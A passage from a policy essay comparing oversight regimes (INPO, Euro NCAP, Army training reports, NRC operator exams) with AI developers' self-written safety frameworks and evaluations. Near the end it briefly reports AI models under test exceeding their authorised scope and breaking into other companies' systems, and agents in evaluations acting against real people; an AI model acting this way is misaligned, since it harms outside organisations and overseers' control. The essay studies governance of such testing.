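INPO writes its standards with the industry's help and aims well above the legal minimum. It inspects each plant about every two years. For the larger reviews, it sends teams of roughly 18 to 25 experts, who look at everything from maintenance to leadership and watch crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO gives each plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5, and its inspectors present their findings to the utility's chief executive. It watches weaker plants more closely and can require the weakest to take specific steps to recover.

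INPO also sends its members reports on accidents and worrying trends. Members must act on the recommendations in the two most serious classes of report, although no statute requires it.

The chief executives of the companies INPO oversees gave it this authority. They sit on its board, and INPO holds a yearly conference for them. If a member won't cooperate, INPO's chief executive talks to the member's chief executive, and may then go to the member's board. The company may also have to appear before INPO's board, whose members run other nuclear plants and don't want another Three Mile Island. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though it can't take away its operating licence. Every company with a licence to operate or build a commercial reactor in the United States has always remained a member.

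INPO's findings also affect what operators pay for insurance, because their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives INPO's reports with their permission. The insurer's influence depends partly on the law. Federal rules require operators to insure their plants against accident damage, so the operator of a badly run plant can't escape this pressure by going uninsured.

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that there were limits to what INPO could do alone. Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, reports that INPO found the plant's performance still declining in December 1985. The next month INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, that standards there were "unacceptably low". In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 after a series of operator errors and criticised the operations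 staff for complacency. Conditions didn't improve enough, and operators had been sleeping in the control room. Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) records that the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant on 31 March 1987.

Pate wrote again on 11 January 1988, while the plant was still closed. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later. By then, according to Three Mile Island Alert, INPO's criticism was public, including its description of the plant as "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". In August the NRC fined the company and the plant's other owners a record $1.25 million, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the company would not contest the fine.

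INPO's inspectors saw the trouble more than a year before the shutdown, and INPO bluntly told the company, a paying member. But the plant ran for another 14 months after Pate's private warning, until the NRC closed it. By the time Pate sent his second letter, which became public, the company had reportedly lost $58 million from the shutdown and needed the NRC's approval to restart. Pressure from the rest of the industry probably helped to push Austin out, although the timing alone can't prove it.

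The NRC and INPO have never been fully separate. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. The NRC also recognises private requirements by acknowledging that the industry's accreditation of training programmes upholds standards that meet the NRC's training rule.

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1979. INPO puts the industry's median capability factor, roughly the share of its maximum output a plant can supply, at more than 93%, and says that radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative mostly credits the utilities' staff. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces any real safety culture to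 the protest movements against nuclear plants, and says the accident led to more regulation and stronger enforcement. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds evidence that plants became safer after the industry lost the friendly regulatory and political environment it had enjoyed since 1954.

All of these could be partly right, but the history doesn't allow a clean comparison. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. The regulator also changed in the same period. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) notes that after the accident, Congress and the NRC put safety at existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones.

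INPO's greatest weakness, by the standards in the table, is secrecy. Members may not pass its reports to outsiders. INPO plausibly argues that plant staff wouldn't speak frankly without this rule. But Pate's first warning about Peach Bottom went to the company's chairman, and people living near the plant had at least as much at stake as he did. The secrecy would be very hard to defend if INPO were the only check on nuclear plants, but it is easier to accept because the NRC, which answers to Congress, inspects the same plants.

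An AI version of INPO would start with some of the same advantages, since few companies build the most advanced models and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, but it was set up to share information and develop good practice among its members, not to inspect and grade them.

Competition would make the next step difficult. For most of INPO's history utilities didn't compete much for customers, so they could lend each other staff without giving much away. Even now, employees on loan and in liaison posts make up about a third of INPO's technical staff, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic would each be reluctant to let the other's engineers spend two weeks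 inside its laboratory. An AI institute would probably have to employ its own inspectors and pay enough to keep them, and it would still lack a regulator like the one that closed Peach Bottom.

### Crash tests and stars

Before 1997, Europeans had no good way to compare the safety of new cars. New models had to pass basic legal crash tests, but nobody published the results, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017). The European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP, began crash-testing popular models and publishing star ratings for them. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory came up with the idea and the UK government quickly supported it, according to Magzter (2022). The Swedish government, the international motoring federation and a consumer-testing organisation backed it too.

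Euro NCAP released its first results on 4 February 1997, covering seven small cars that were all legal to sell. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four, and the Rover 100 earned one. In the Rover, the dummy's head missed the airbag and hit the front pillar, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*.

According to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's tests, claiming that they would have to build cars "like battering rams" and that no car could earn four stars. A Volvo earned four stars five months later, and the Renault Laguna earned the first five-star rating in 2001. Carmakers then said that five stars was too much to ask of a very small car, but Renault's Modus earned five in 2004. By then several manufacturers were advertising their stars.

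Sales of the Rover 100 collapsed, and Rover withdrew it within six months, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* (2017). The car was an update of a 1980 design and might have been withdrawn soon anyway. Rivals with two stars stayed on sale, which suggests that at first carmakers mainly needed to avoid coming last.

The European Commission reports that cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars are about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than cars with two stars or no rating. The ratings may not have caused the difference, since a manufacturer that took safety seriously might have built a safer car anyway. The Commission credits both Euro NCAP and legislation with changing car design, but in 2000 it called Euro NCAP the most important single mechanism for improving vehicle safety.

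Euro NCAP gained its influence mainly by publishing its test results, helped by competition between manufacturers. Government support also made the programme harder to dismiss as a stunt. Anyone can buy a new car and crash-test it, so a manufacturer can't prevent a test by refusing to take part.

Euro NCAP sets safety requirements for cars without banning those that score poorly. It gave the Fiat Punto zero stars in December 2017 and the Renault Zoe zero stars in 2021, but dealers could still lawfully sell both. The Punto had earned five stars in 2005. Over the next twelve years, Euro NCAP raised its requirements so much that the ageing design no longer earned any, and it didn't need a legislature's permission to do so. AI testers would find this freedom useful, because new models can make a test obsolete within months.

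Parts of the method transfer quite easily to AI. Outsiders can pay for access to a released model, or download it if the developer allows, and publish what they find. But a tester who wants to examine a model before release, or without its safeguards, usually needs the developer's help. A crash tester can wait until a car is on sale because a few weeks of sales won't cause a catastrophe, but a rating published after release might come too late for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

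AI ratings also face a problem that car ratings don't, because a business may want the ability that worries a tester. If a model breaks through a simulated company network, security firms may see the result as a good reason to buy it. A star rating would therefore suit a safety test better than a capability test.

### The shadow of the regulator

Sceptics argue that private rules work only when companies fear something worse from the state. Scharpf calls this the "shadow of hierarchy". On this view, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to command.

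Peach Bottom supports the sceptics. INPO's warning was accurate and early, but it took a government order to close the plant. The operators also created INPO just after an accident that was bound to bring tougher regulation. The threat of government action can also weaken. In 2026 Congress and the administration were changing the NRC to make it faster and more efficient, and the Energy Innovation Reform Project warned them not to damage public confidence in the agency's independent oversight. If the NRC became less willing to close a plant, operators would have less reason to listen to INPO.

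Euro NCAP is a good counterexample to the strongest version of this claim. The law set a minimum, and cars that met it remained legal even if they earned zero stars. Manufacturers went far beyond the minimum because buyers could see the results and choose another car. Sceptics can fairly answer that two governments backed the programme and that new legislation arrived alongside it. But backing a rating scheme is very different from threatening to ban cars that rate poorly.

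The reply has a limit that is important for AI. Euro NCAP also tested how badly cars injured pedestrians, and the European Commission called carmakers' response to those tests "very poor". Some time after Euro NCAP's tenth anniversary, the Commission reported that only one car had ever earned four stars for pedestrian protection and that fewer than 7% had earned three. It expected improvement only once new legislation came into force. Since Euro NCAP published both occupant and pedestrian ratings for the same manufacturers, the likeliest explanation for the difference is that buyers pay for their own safety much more readily than for other people's.

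Many of the most important AI dangers fall on people other than the customer, as a car's danger to pedestrians does. A company that buys a coding assistant will care whether it deletes the company's files, so published ratings could push developers to fix that without state involvement. The company has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone else build a biological weapon. Ratings alone would probably do little about that danger, so a body that sets tests for it would need a regulator, or some other pressure that doesn't depend on customers, to change developers' behaviour.

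## Mandatory training and examinations derived from higher authority

The US Army can order soldiers and units to train, evaluate them, and punish those who refuse, so it doesn't need pressure from customers, insurers or rivals to make them take its tests. If the power to give orders were enough to make test requirements work, the Army's should work very well.

These training and examination rules are derived requirements, meaning each can be traced step by step to a higher authority such as a statute. The licensing of American nuclear operators also starts from a statute, but the regulator lets the plant do much of the work.

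### From statute to soldier

Army training requirements can derive from acts of Congress, the highest authority in the Army's chain. For example, the U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-04 (Initial Entry Training for Reserve Component Soldiers)* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Army in March 2025, cites Title 10, the body of federal law on the armed forces, and a 1992 act that Congress later amended. Army Regulation 350-1 (AR 350-1), the Army's main regulation on training, incorporated the directive in its edition of 1 June 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *NEW Army Training Requirements Regulation* (2025).

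Only Congress can change a training requirement set by statute. In September 2025 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the new name for the Department of Defense), wanted to stop requiring refresher training on human trafficking at fixed intervals. His memo, *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), ordered that change only "after appropriate legislation is enacted", because he couldn't drop the requirement on his own.

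Department policy ranks below the statute and includes a list of subjects that all the services must teach. The secretary can add to or shorten this list within the law, and the same memo removed Privacy Act training from it.

The Army then writes its own regulations to carry out the department's policies. For example, the U.S. Army's *AR 621-5* (2026), an education regulation, names four department policies that it implements. The Secretary of the Army can override a regulation by issuing a directive. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2026-07 (Army Physical Fitness Standards)* (2026) prevails over AR 350-1 wherever the two conflict. Under this directive, officers in combat specialties who fail the required test twice in a row may have to leave the Army if they refuse a transfer to another branch or don't qualify for one.

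Under the previous edition of AR 350-1, the U.S. Army's *Army Training and Leader Development* (2017), the deputy chief of staff for operations, plans and training approved every Army-level training requirement, and lower commands could add more. Army regulations usually specify who may grant a waiver. Under AR 621-5, the office responsible for the regulation can grant one if the law allows it. A unit requesting a waiver must explain the expected benefits and have its senior legal officer review the request.

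From AR 350-1, some requirements go straight to each soldier as a class or an online course. Others concern what a unit must be able to do together in war, and these reach the soldier through a mission-essential task list.

An infantry company's list of mission-essential tasks might include attacking a defended position. Company commanders work from a standard list but have considerable freedom in using it. According to the U.S. Army's *MET Assessment Initiates the Training Management Cycle* (2026), units rarely have the time and resources to become fully proficient at every task. A commander therefore picks priorities that support those of the next commander up, and the two discuss the choice. A task outside those priorities may get little training even though nobody has waived it.

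For each task, the Army publishes a training and evaluation outline that divides the task into steps and sub-steps an evaluator can check. The Army's training offices write the standard, not the company being evaluated. The company can read the outline in advance and practise every step. This makes sense for soldiers because practising every step of an attack teaches a company something about attacking. But an AI developer that trains a model on a published test may raise the model's score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

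### Why a commander needs outsiders

The Army allows both internal and external evaluators. Internal evaluators belong to the unit and may take part in the exercise they evaluate, while external evaluators don't take part. Commanders train and certify both, and the evaluators record what they see against the outline.

Outside evaluators are useful even in an army, where a general can order a company to be ready, because an order can't make the company's report accurate. The company's own officers want a good rating, and they may be too busy running an attack to notice that half the radios have failed. Someone from another unit has less to gain from a good rating and more time to check the radios.

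The Army sets the standard and external evaluators may observe the test, but under Army doctrine only commanders assess training. They rate the unit as trained, practised or untrained on each task. They must weigh the evaluators' records with other evidence, including their own observations, and they may lower a rating if experienced soldiers have left since the exercise. A commander who wants a flattering rating has some room to explain away a bad evaluation, although the written record makes that harder.

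### Examining nuclear operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators as well as reactors. Applicants for an operator license must pass a written examination and a practical operating test. The operator-licensing rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, are based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. They require examiners to use NUREG-1021, a manual of examination standards.

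The NRC used to prepare the examinations itself, but in the 1990s it tried letting plants do it. In June 1996 its staff recommended extending the trial on a voluntary basis until a new rule could require every plant to prepare its own. The commissioners agreed to the extension but asked for an analysis of the pros, cons and vulnerabilities (Federal Register, 1999). In *Proposed Rule*, the agency's executive director proposed the compulsory version (Callan, 1997). By 1998 the staff had decided to allow plants to prepare the examinations rather than require them to (NRC, 1998), and the final rule appeared in April 1999.

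The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued that writing good examinations requires detailed knowledge of the plant, especially for questions that demand more than recall. This is plausible, because operators have to know what each valve does at a particular plant, and the people who work there know that best. But the company running the plant also needs licensed operators to fill its shifts, so it has an interest in an examination that its candidates can pass.

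The current rule, which eCFR's *§ 55.40 Implementation* reproduces as of July 2026, deals with this by dividing the work.

| Role | Written examination | Operating test |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | NRC sets the criteria; the plant may draft the questions; NRC must approve them | NRC sets the criteria; the plant may draft the test; NRC must approve it |
| Running | The plant may supervise it | NRC |
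| Judging | The plant may grade it | NRC |
| Acting | NRC grants or refuses the licence | NRC grants or refuses the licence |

The examination must follow the edition of NUREG-1021 in effect six months before it is given, so a plant can't benefit from arguing for easier criteria shortly beforehand. The plant must keep the questions secure, and one of its authorised representatives must approve the draft before the NRC sees it. A plant can ask the NRC to do all the work instead, and the NRC can take the work back even if the plant wants to keep it.

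Callan gave two reasons for retaining that last power. The NRC might lose confidence in a plant's ability to write acceptable tests, and it needed to write some tests itself to maintain its skill. A regulator that only reviews other people's examinations may slowly lose the ability to recognise a bad one. Its approval would then mean little, even though its legal powers had not changed.

The plant also influences the examination's content. According to FindLaw's text of the neighbouring rule, the questions draw partly on the plant's own systematic analysis of what its operators do. But the rule also lists 14 subjects for the examination to sample, beginning with the fundamentals of reactor theory, so the plant does not decide alone which parts of the job the examination covers.

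Even a well-designed examination tests only some of what matters. In the 1980s, operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant slept in the control room, although their jobs required a licence. An examination can show that operators know how to shut down a reactor, but not that they will stay awake on a quiet night shift. In AI terms, such an examination is closer to a capability test than to a safety test.

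### What derivation supplies

A derived requirement can be traced to the authority it comes from. Plant managers who object to the operating test can look up the regulation and the statute behind it. Traceability also limits senior officials, as Hegseth's trafficking memo shows.

Derivation also makes results easier to compare. Two infantry companies that follow the same outline attempt the same steps, so a brigade commander can compare their results directly. If each company wrote its own outline, one that rated itself "trained" might have set an easier standard.

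Soldiers and plant operators also have a duty to comply, and they know what may happen if they don't, so a commander doesn't need to persuade each soldier that a fitness test is worth taking. A unit that objects to a requirement can ask the responsible office for a waiver, and opponents of the underlying statute can ask Congress to amend it. Both routes are slow, and an outdated requirement can remain in force for years while people challenge it.

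None of this is evidence that the test measures readiness. Getting that evidence would require comparing results with later performance, for example by checking whether companies that scored well on an attack in training also did better against a skilled opponent. The best-documented problem with the Army's mandatory training is that soldiers often never did it.

### 297 days of training in 256 days

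In 2001 the Army's chief of staff asked a group of officers studying at the Army War College to find out how much training the Army required of its company commanders, and to recommend eliminating or changing half of the tasks not directly related to combat. Wong, the group's faculty adviser, reported the results in *Stifled Innovation?* (2002).

The group first worked out how many days a company had by subtracting 109 from 365 for weekends, holidays and other lost time, which left 256. This count was generous because the group assumed that companies would train on eight weekends a year and made no allowance for four-day weekends. The Army's own planning figure was 242 days.

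The group then visited four major commands, three corps and eight divisions to gather every training requirement it could find, and found more than 100. It estimated how long each would take from Army data and the judgement of a panel of former battalion commanders, assuming a ten-hour working day. A class on the benefits of an honourable discharge, for instance, took about an hour a year. The total came to about 297 days, 41 more than a company had, so a company that trained on every available day would have completed only about 86% of what its superiors required.

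The total is an estimate, and the real shortage may have been smaller because a company can sometimes practise two tasks in one exercise. But on these figures, commanders had no time left to plan training of their own, an issue that also interested the group.

More surprisingly, about 254 of the 297 days went on tasks directly related to a unit's combat mission, such as marksmanship and maintenance. Only 43 went on subjects such as equal opportunity. The chief of staff had in mind cutting half of those 43 days, which would have returned about 21 days and still left the company 20 days short. Cutting all of them would have left two days free in the year.

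Most non-combat requirements came from the Army's headquarters and its major commands, while most combat requirements came from divisions and the levels below them. Each headquarters could have had a good reason for everything it added, but nobody was responsible for the total, which led to the overload.

Many of the more than 180 company commanders interviewed thought the non-combat subjects were valuable and didn't want to abolish them. But when time ran out, they usually cut those subjects first because fewer people would notice. One commander described handing soldiers a tag printed with the Army's values, telling them to live by it, and cancelling the class.

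### What the reports said

An Army company that skips required training still has to report on it. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, investigated what those reports contained by talking with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains at two training posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

Officers often began by insisting that they had never given a false report, but after about 20 minutes they usually hinted otherwise. One captain said that when computers were scarce, the smartest soldier in a nine-man squad took an online course nine times to get a certificate for each member. Another captain had found a platoon sergeant printing certificates with other people's names on them. A third described a unit in a war zone whose headquarters required a quarterly session on preventing sexual assault.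 The officers told the platoons to gather round the radio, said "Don't touch girls", and reported the training as done.

Several Pentagon staff officers who received the reports told Wong and Gerras that they knew the figures were wrong, and one admitted to having sent in false figures in an earlier job. So soldiers lost time producing certificates from which headquarters learned very little.

The trafficking course shows how a requirement can go wrong as it passes down the chain of command. Congress presumably wanted soldiers to be able to recognise trafficking. At the level of an Army company, the requirement had become an hour-long course and a completion rate on a slide. One officer said that a commander who truthfully reported 85% would look like a failure, because every other commander in the Army had reported 100%. Each level had the authority to impose the requirement, but Congress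 could learn almost nothing from a 100% completion rate about what soldiers had learned.

Wong and Gerras didn't draw a random sample or count false reports, so their discussions can't support their claim that most officers routinely lie. The 297-day figure they cite isn't fully independent evidence, since Wong was responsible for that too. But their central argument doesn't depend on the discussions. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks while preparing to deploy. If no company could finish the work and the reports almost always showed 100%, many of the reports must have been false.

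The Army's treatment of mission-essential tasks offers a partial remedy. A commander can rate a unit as untrained on one of these tasks, because doctrine accepts that no unit can master everything. Wong and Gerras report that units rarely had the option of admitting they hadn't finished the mandatory courses. People are much more likely to tell the truth when the form lets them report a shortfall, but that option doesn't guarantee accurate reports. Officers also described inflated reports about vehicles, and one colonel said that ratings of allied forces tended to fall when an American unit arrived to train them and rise when it was ready to leave.

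Wong and Gerras wanted a central authority to review the total load of requirements. They also wanted the Army to verify minor matters by sampling or auditing rather than by an officer's signature. An inspector who questions soldiers on unannounced visits to ten companies will probably learn more than a headquarters that collects a thousand reports of full compliance.

Too many requirements can't be the whole explanation, though. A War College study had already found inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army" in 1970.

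### The cuts since 2025

In April 2025 the Army announced a shorter AR 350-1. The U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness* (2025) reports a cut in mandatory training tasks from 24 to 17, while Military Times' *Army slashes mandatory training requirements with regulation update* (2025) reports a cut from 27 to 16. The Army removed resilience training, which according to Task & Purpose taught soldiers and commanders to cope with stress and adversity. It made other subjects optional at the commander's discretion, including the law of war and defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

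The Army said it wanted to save time by removing administrative burdens so that small units could concentrate on fighting. General Randy George, the chief of staff, had already told commanders to drop whatever didn't contribute to that. Hegseth gave much the same reason in his September memo. He also relaxed how often troops must take cybersecurity training and encouraged the services to let people skip a refresher course by passing a test.

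That last idea partly fixes the certificate problem, because a test measures what someone knows, while a certificate of attendance may show only that a computer was on. The test would work better if someone supervised it. The Army has since moved its cyber awareness course to a central system that tracks completion more closely, according to the U.S. Army's *Army modernizes training for digital future* (2026). That should make home-made certificates harder to pass off, but a completion record can't by itself show which soldier took the course.

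Making a subject optional could also harm civilians, because a commander who is short of time is now allowed to leave out training on the law of war. Wong and Gerras would at least prefer an open decision to omit training over a false certificate that it was completed. However, they wanted senior leaders to make that decision, and the new regulation leaves several such decisions to lower-level commanders.

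The number of subjects also doesn't show how many days the Army has saved. If the 2002 proportions still hold, companies ran out of time more because of combat training that divisions and lower headquarters had added than because of the non-combat courses. Those commands can keep adding combat training even though the Army has shortened its own list.

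## Evaluation tasks drafted inside AI companies

A requirement is internally drafted if the organisation it applies to writes it, approves it and may change it. An AI developer can write its own standards for almost everything in this way. It decides which dangers to test for, chooses the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the rules later.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks of this kind. The companies adopted them voluntarily, although some laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

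### Who decides

Anthropic gives the most detail about who does what. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers four dangers. The first two are AI systems that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and systems that replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The other two are systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and systems that automate research or dramatically speed it up.

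Anthropic's policy does not list tests. The company says AI is changing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It used to name these evaluations beforehand, but in October 2024 it switched to requiring an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

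At Anthropic, staff choose the evaluation tasks. The company's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, then ask colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, to criticise it. The report then goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what happens to the models.

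The board learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the board's members. Both must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect, but it does not need outsiders' approval.

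OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI chooses areas where the danger meets all five of its criteria, which are that it be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The measurability criterion is awkward because it excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, however severe.

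OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. There are reasonable arguments for leaving it out, but OpenAI didn't have to persuade anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Proposed amendments to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework go through the same process. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the new structure was more sensible than the old one, but that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

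Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without further protection. Google DeepMind defines the levels and tests for them. *The Frontier Safety Framework* says the company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", so Google DeepMind decides when to involve them unless a law requires it. The April 2026 version is the fourth in two years and the first with a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, considers it an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement.

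All three companies therefore control their tests from start to finish, although they sometimes invite outsiders to help.

### One threshold, from policy to release

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best-documented example of a framework leading to a test and then to a decision. It addresses the worry that AI could speed up AI research so much that every other danger could arrive before anyone has prepared.

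Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and reworded it in February, April and July 2026. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

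Under the July wording, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. First, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Second, AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Taking "double" to mean an 18-fold increase would make the threshold far lower. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count as doubling the rate of progress, because progress may not keep pace with their output.

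No single exercise can test for this, so Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into one index and measures how fast the index rises. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company concluded that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, so the threshold had not been reached.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, then checked that part of the report at Anthropic's invitation, with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic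 still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

A gap of 0.03 is far too small to be conclusive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, in a wider 11-week investigation, estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would have reached the policy's threshold if only part of the interval had to be above two, but would be well short of it if the whole interval did. The policy doesn't specify which rule applies, so the decision depends on how Anthropic's leaders interpret the evidence.

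METR also reported that employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These ratings came from informal polls and interviews, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. But the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows how much the result depended on Anthropic's choice to measure progress instead of productivity.

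Anthropic made the announcement in an unusual place, the prospectus for its upcoming sale of shares to the public, where it had to describe its risks to investors. In an amendment of 2 November, it warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it published the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said it didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in another amendment, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

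These statements are compatible, since the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed progress. Counting expected progress is reasonable because by the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the research that caused it is over, and Anthropic admits that it has missed an acceleration before. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way METR checked the August figures, and Anthropic had METR leave its forecasts for future models out of the published assessment.

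The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop when it reaches the threshold. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats, do ambitious security research, and examine its models more systematically for bad behaviour. It must also get an outside review of any Risk Report if it has removed information an outside researcher would need. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. It had earlier told investors it was considering changes to the policy, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

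On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for AI research. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic chose these steps, and nobody could have predicted them from the policy, though they seem connected to the threshold it had met three weeks earlier.

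### The pause pledge and other decisions

Anthropic's commitments were stronger until February 2026. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model, or even keep it in storage, only if the model was far enough from the danger thresholds or Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better. Anthropic described the rewrite as keeping what had worked and improving the rest.

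Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company pauses and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The public, meanwhile, is exposed to the combined risk from all developers. This could well be true, but any company with a product to sell would like to believe it. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected to need to, and its own policy concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

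Anthropic still makes a narrower pledge. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, according to Amodei, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the pledge will seldom apply.

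In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on when making important decisions, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in the future. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule. In a second post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

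Smaller changes had followed a similar course. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some specified tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, and it also changed the policy's wording on the replaced tasks and the safety margin.

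Anthropic's reasons were sensible. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to rush, and a good test every six months may well be more useful than a poor one every three. But an outsider would see much the same thing if a company were loosening rules it had found inconvenient. Anthropic did publish the list, which very few organisations would do.

Developers have also made costly decisions that no outsider ordered, such as Anthropic's six-week delay. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, though, since Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day.

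OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after a few days of internal tests on its upcoming Astra model, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. OpenAI still began a limited release two days later, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

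OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Later in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests that OpenAI wrote and ran itself. This is good evidence that a company's own tests can restrain it, but the evidence would be stronger if outsiders also knew how often OpenAI had released a model despite worrying results.

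Internal testing can cause damage outside the company. In 2026, models under test at AI companies broke into other companies' systems, most prominently in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developers decided how realistic the tests should be and how to contain them, but the organisations whose systems the models entered had no say in either decision. Having someone else run the tests wouldn't automatically prevent such damage, since agents in AISI's evaluations also acted against real people.

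### Twelve frameworks compared

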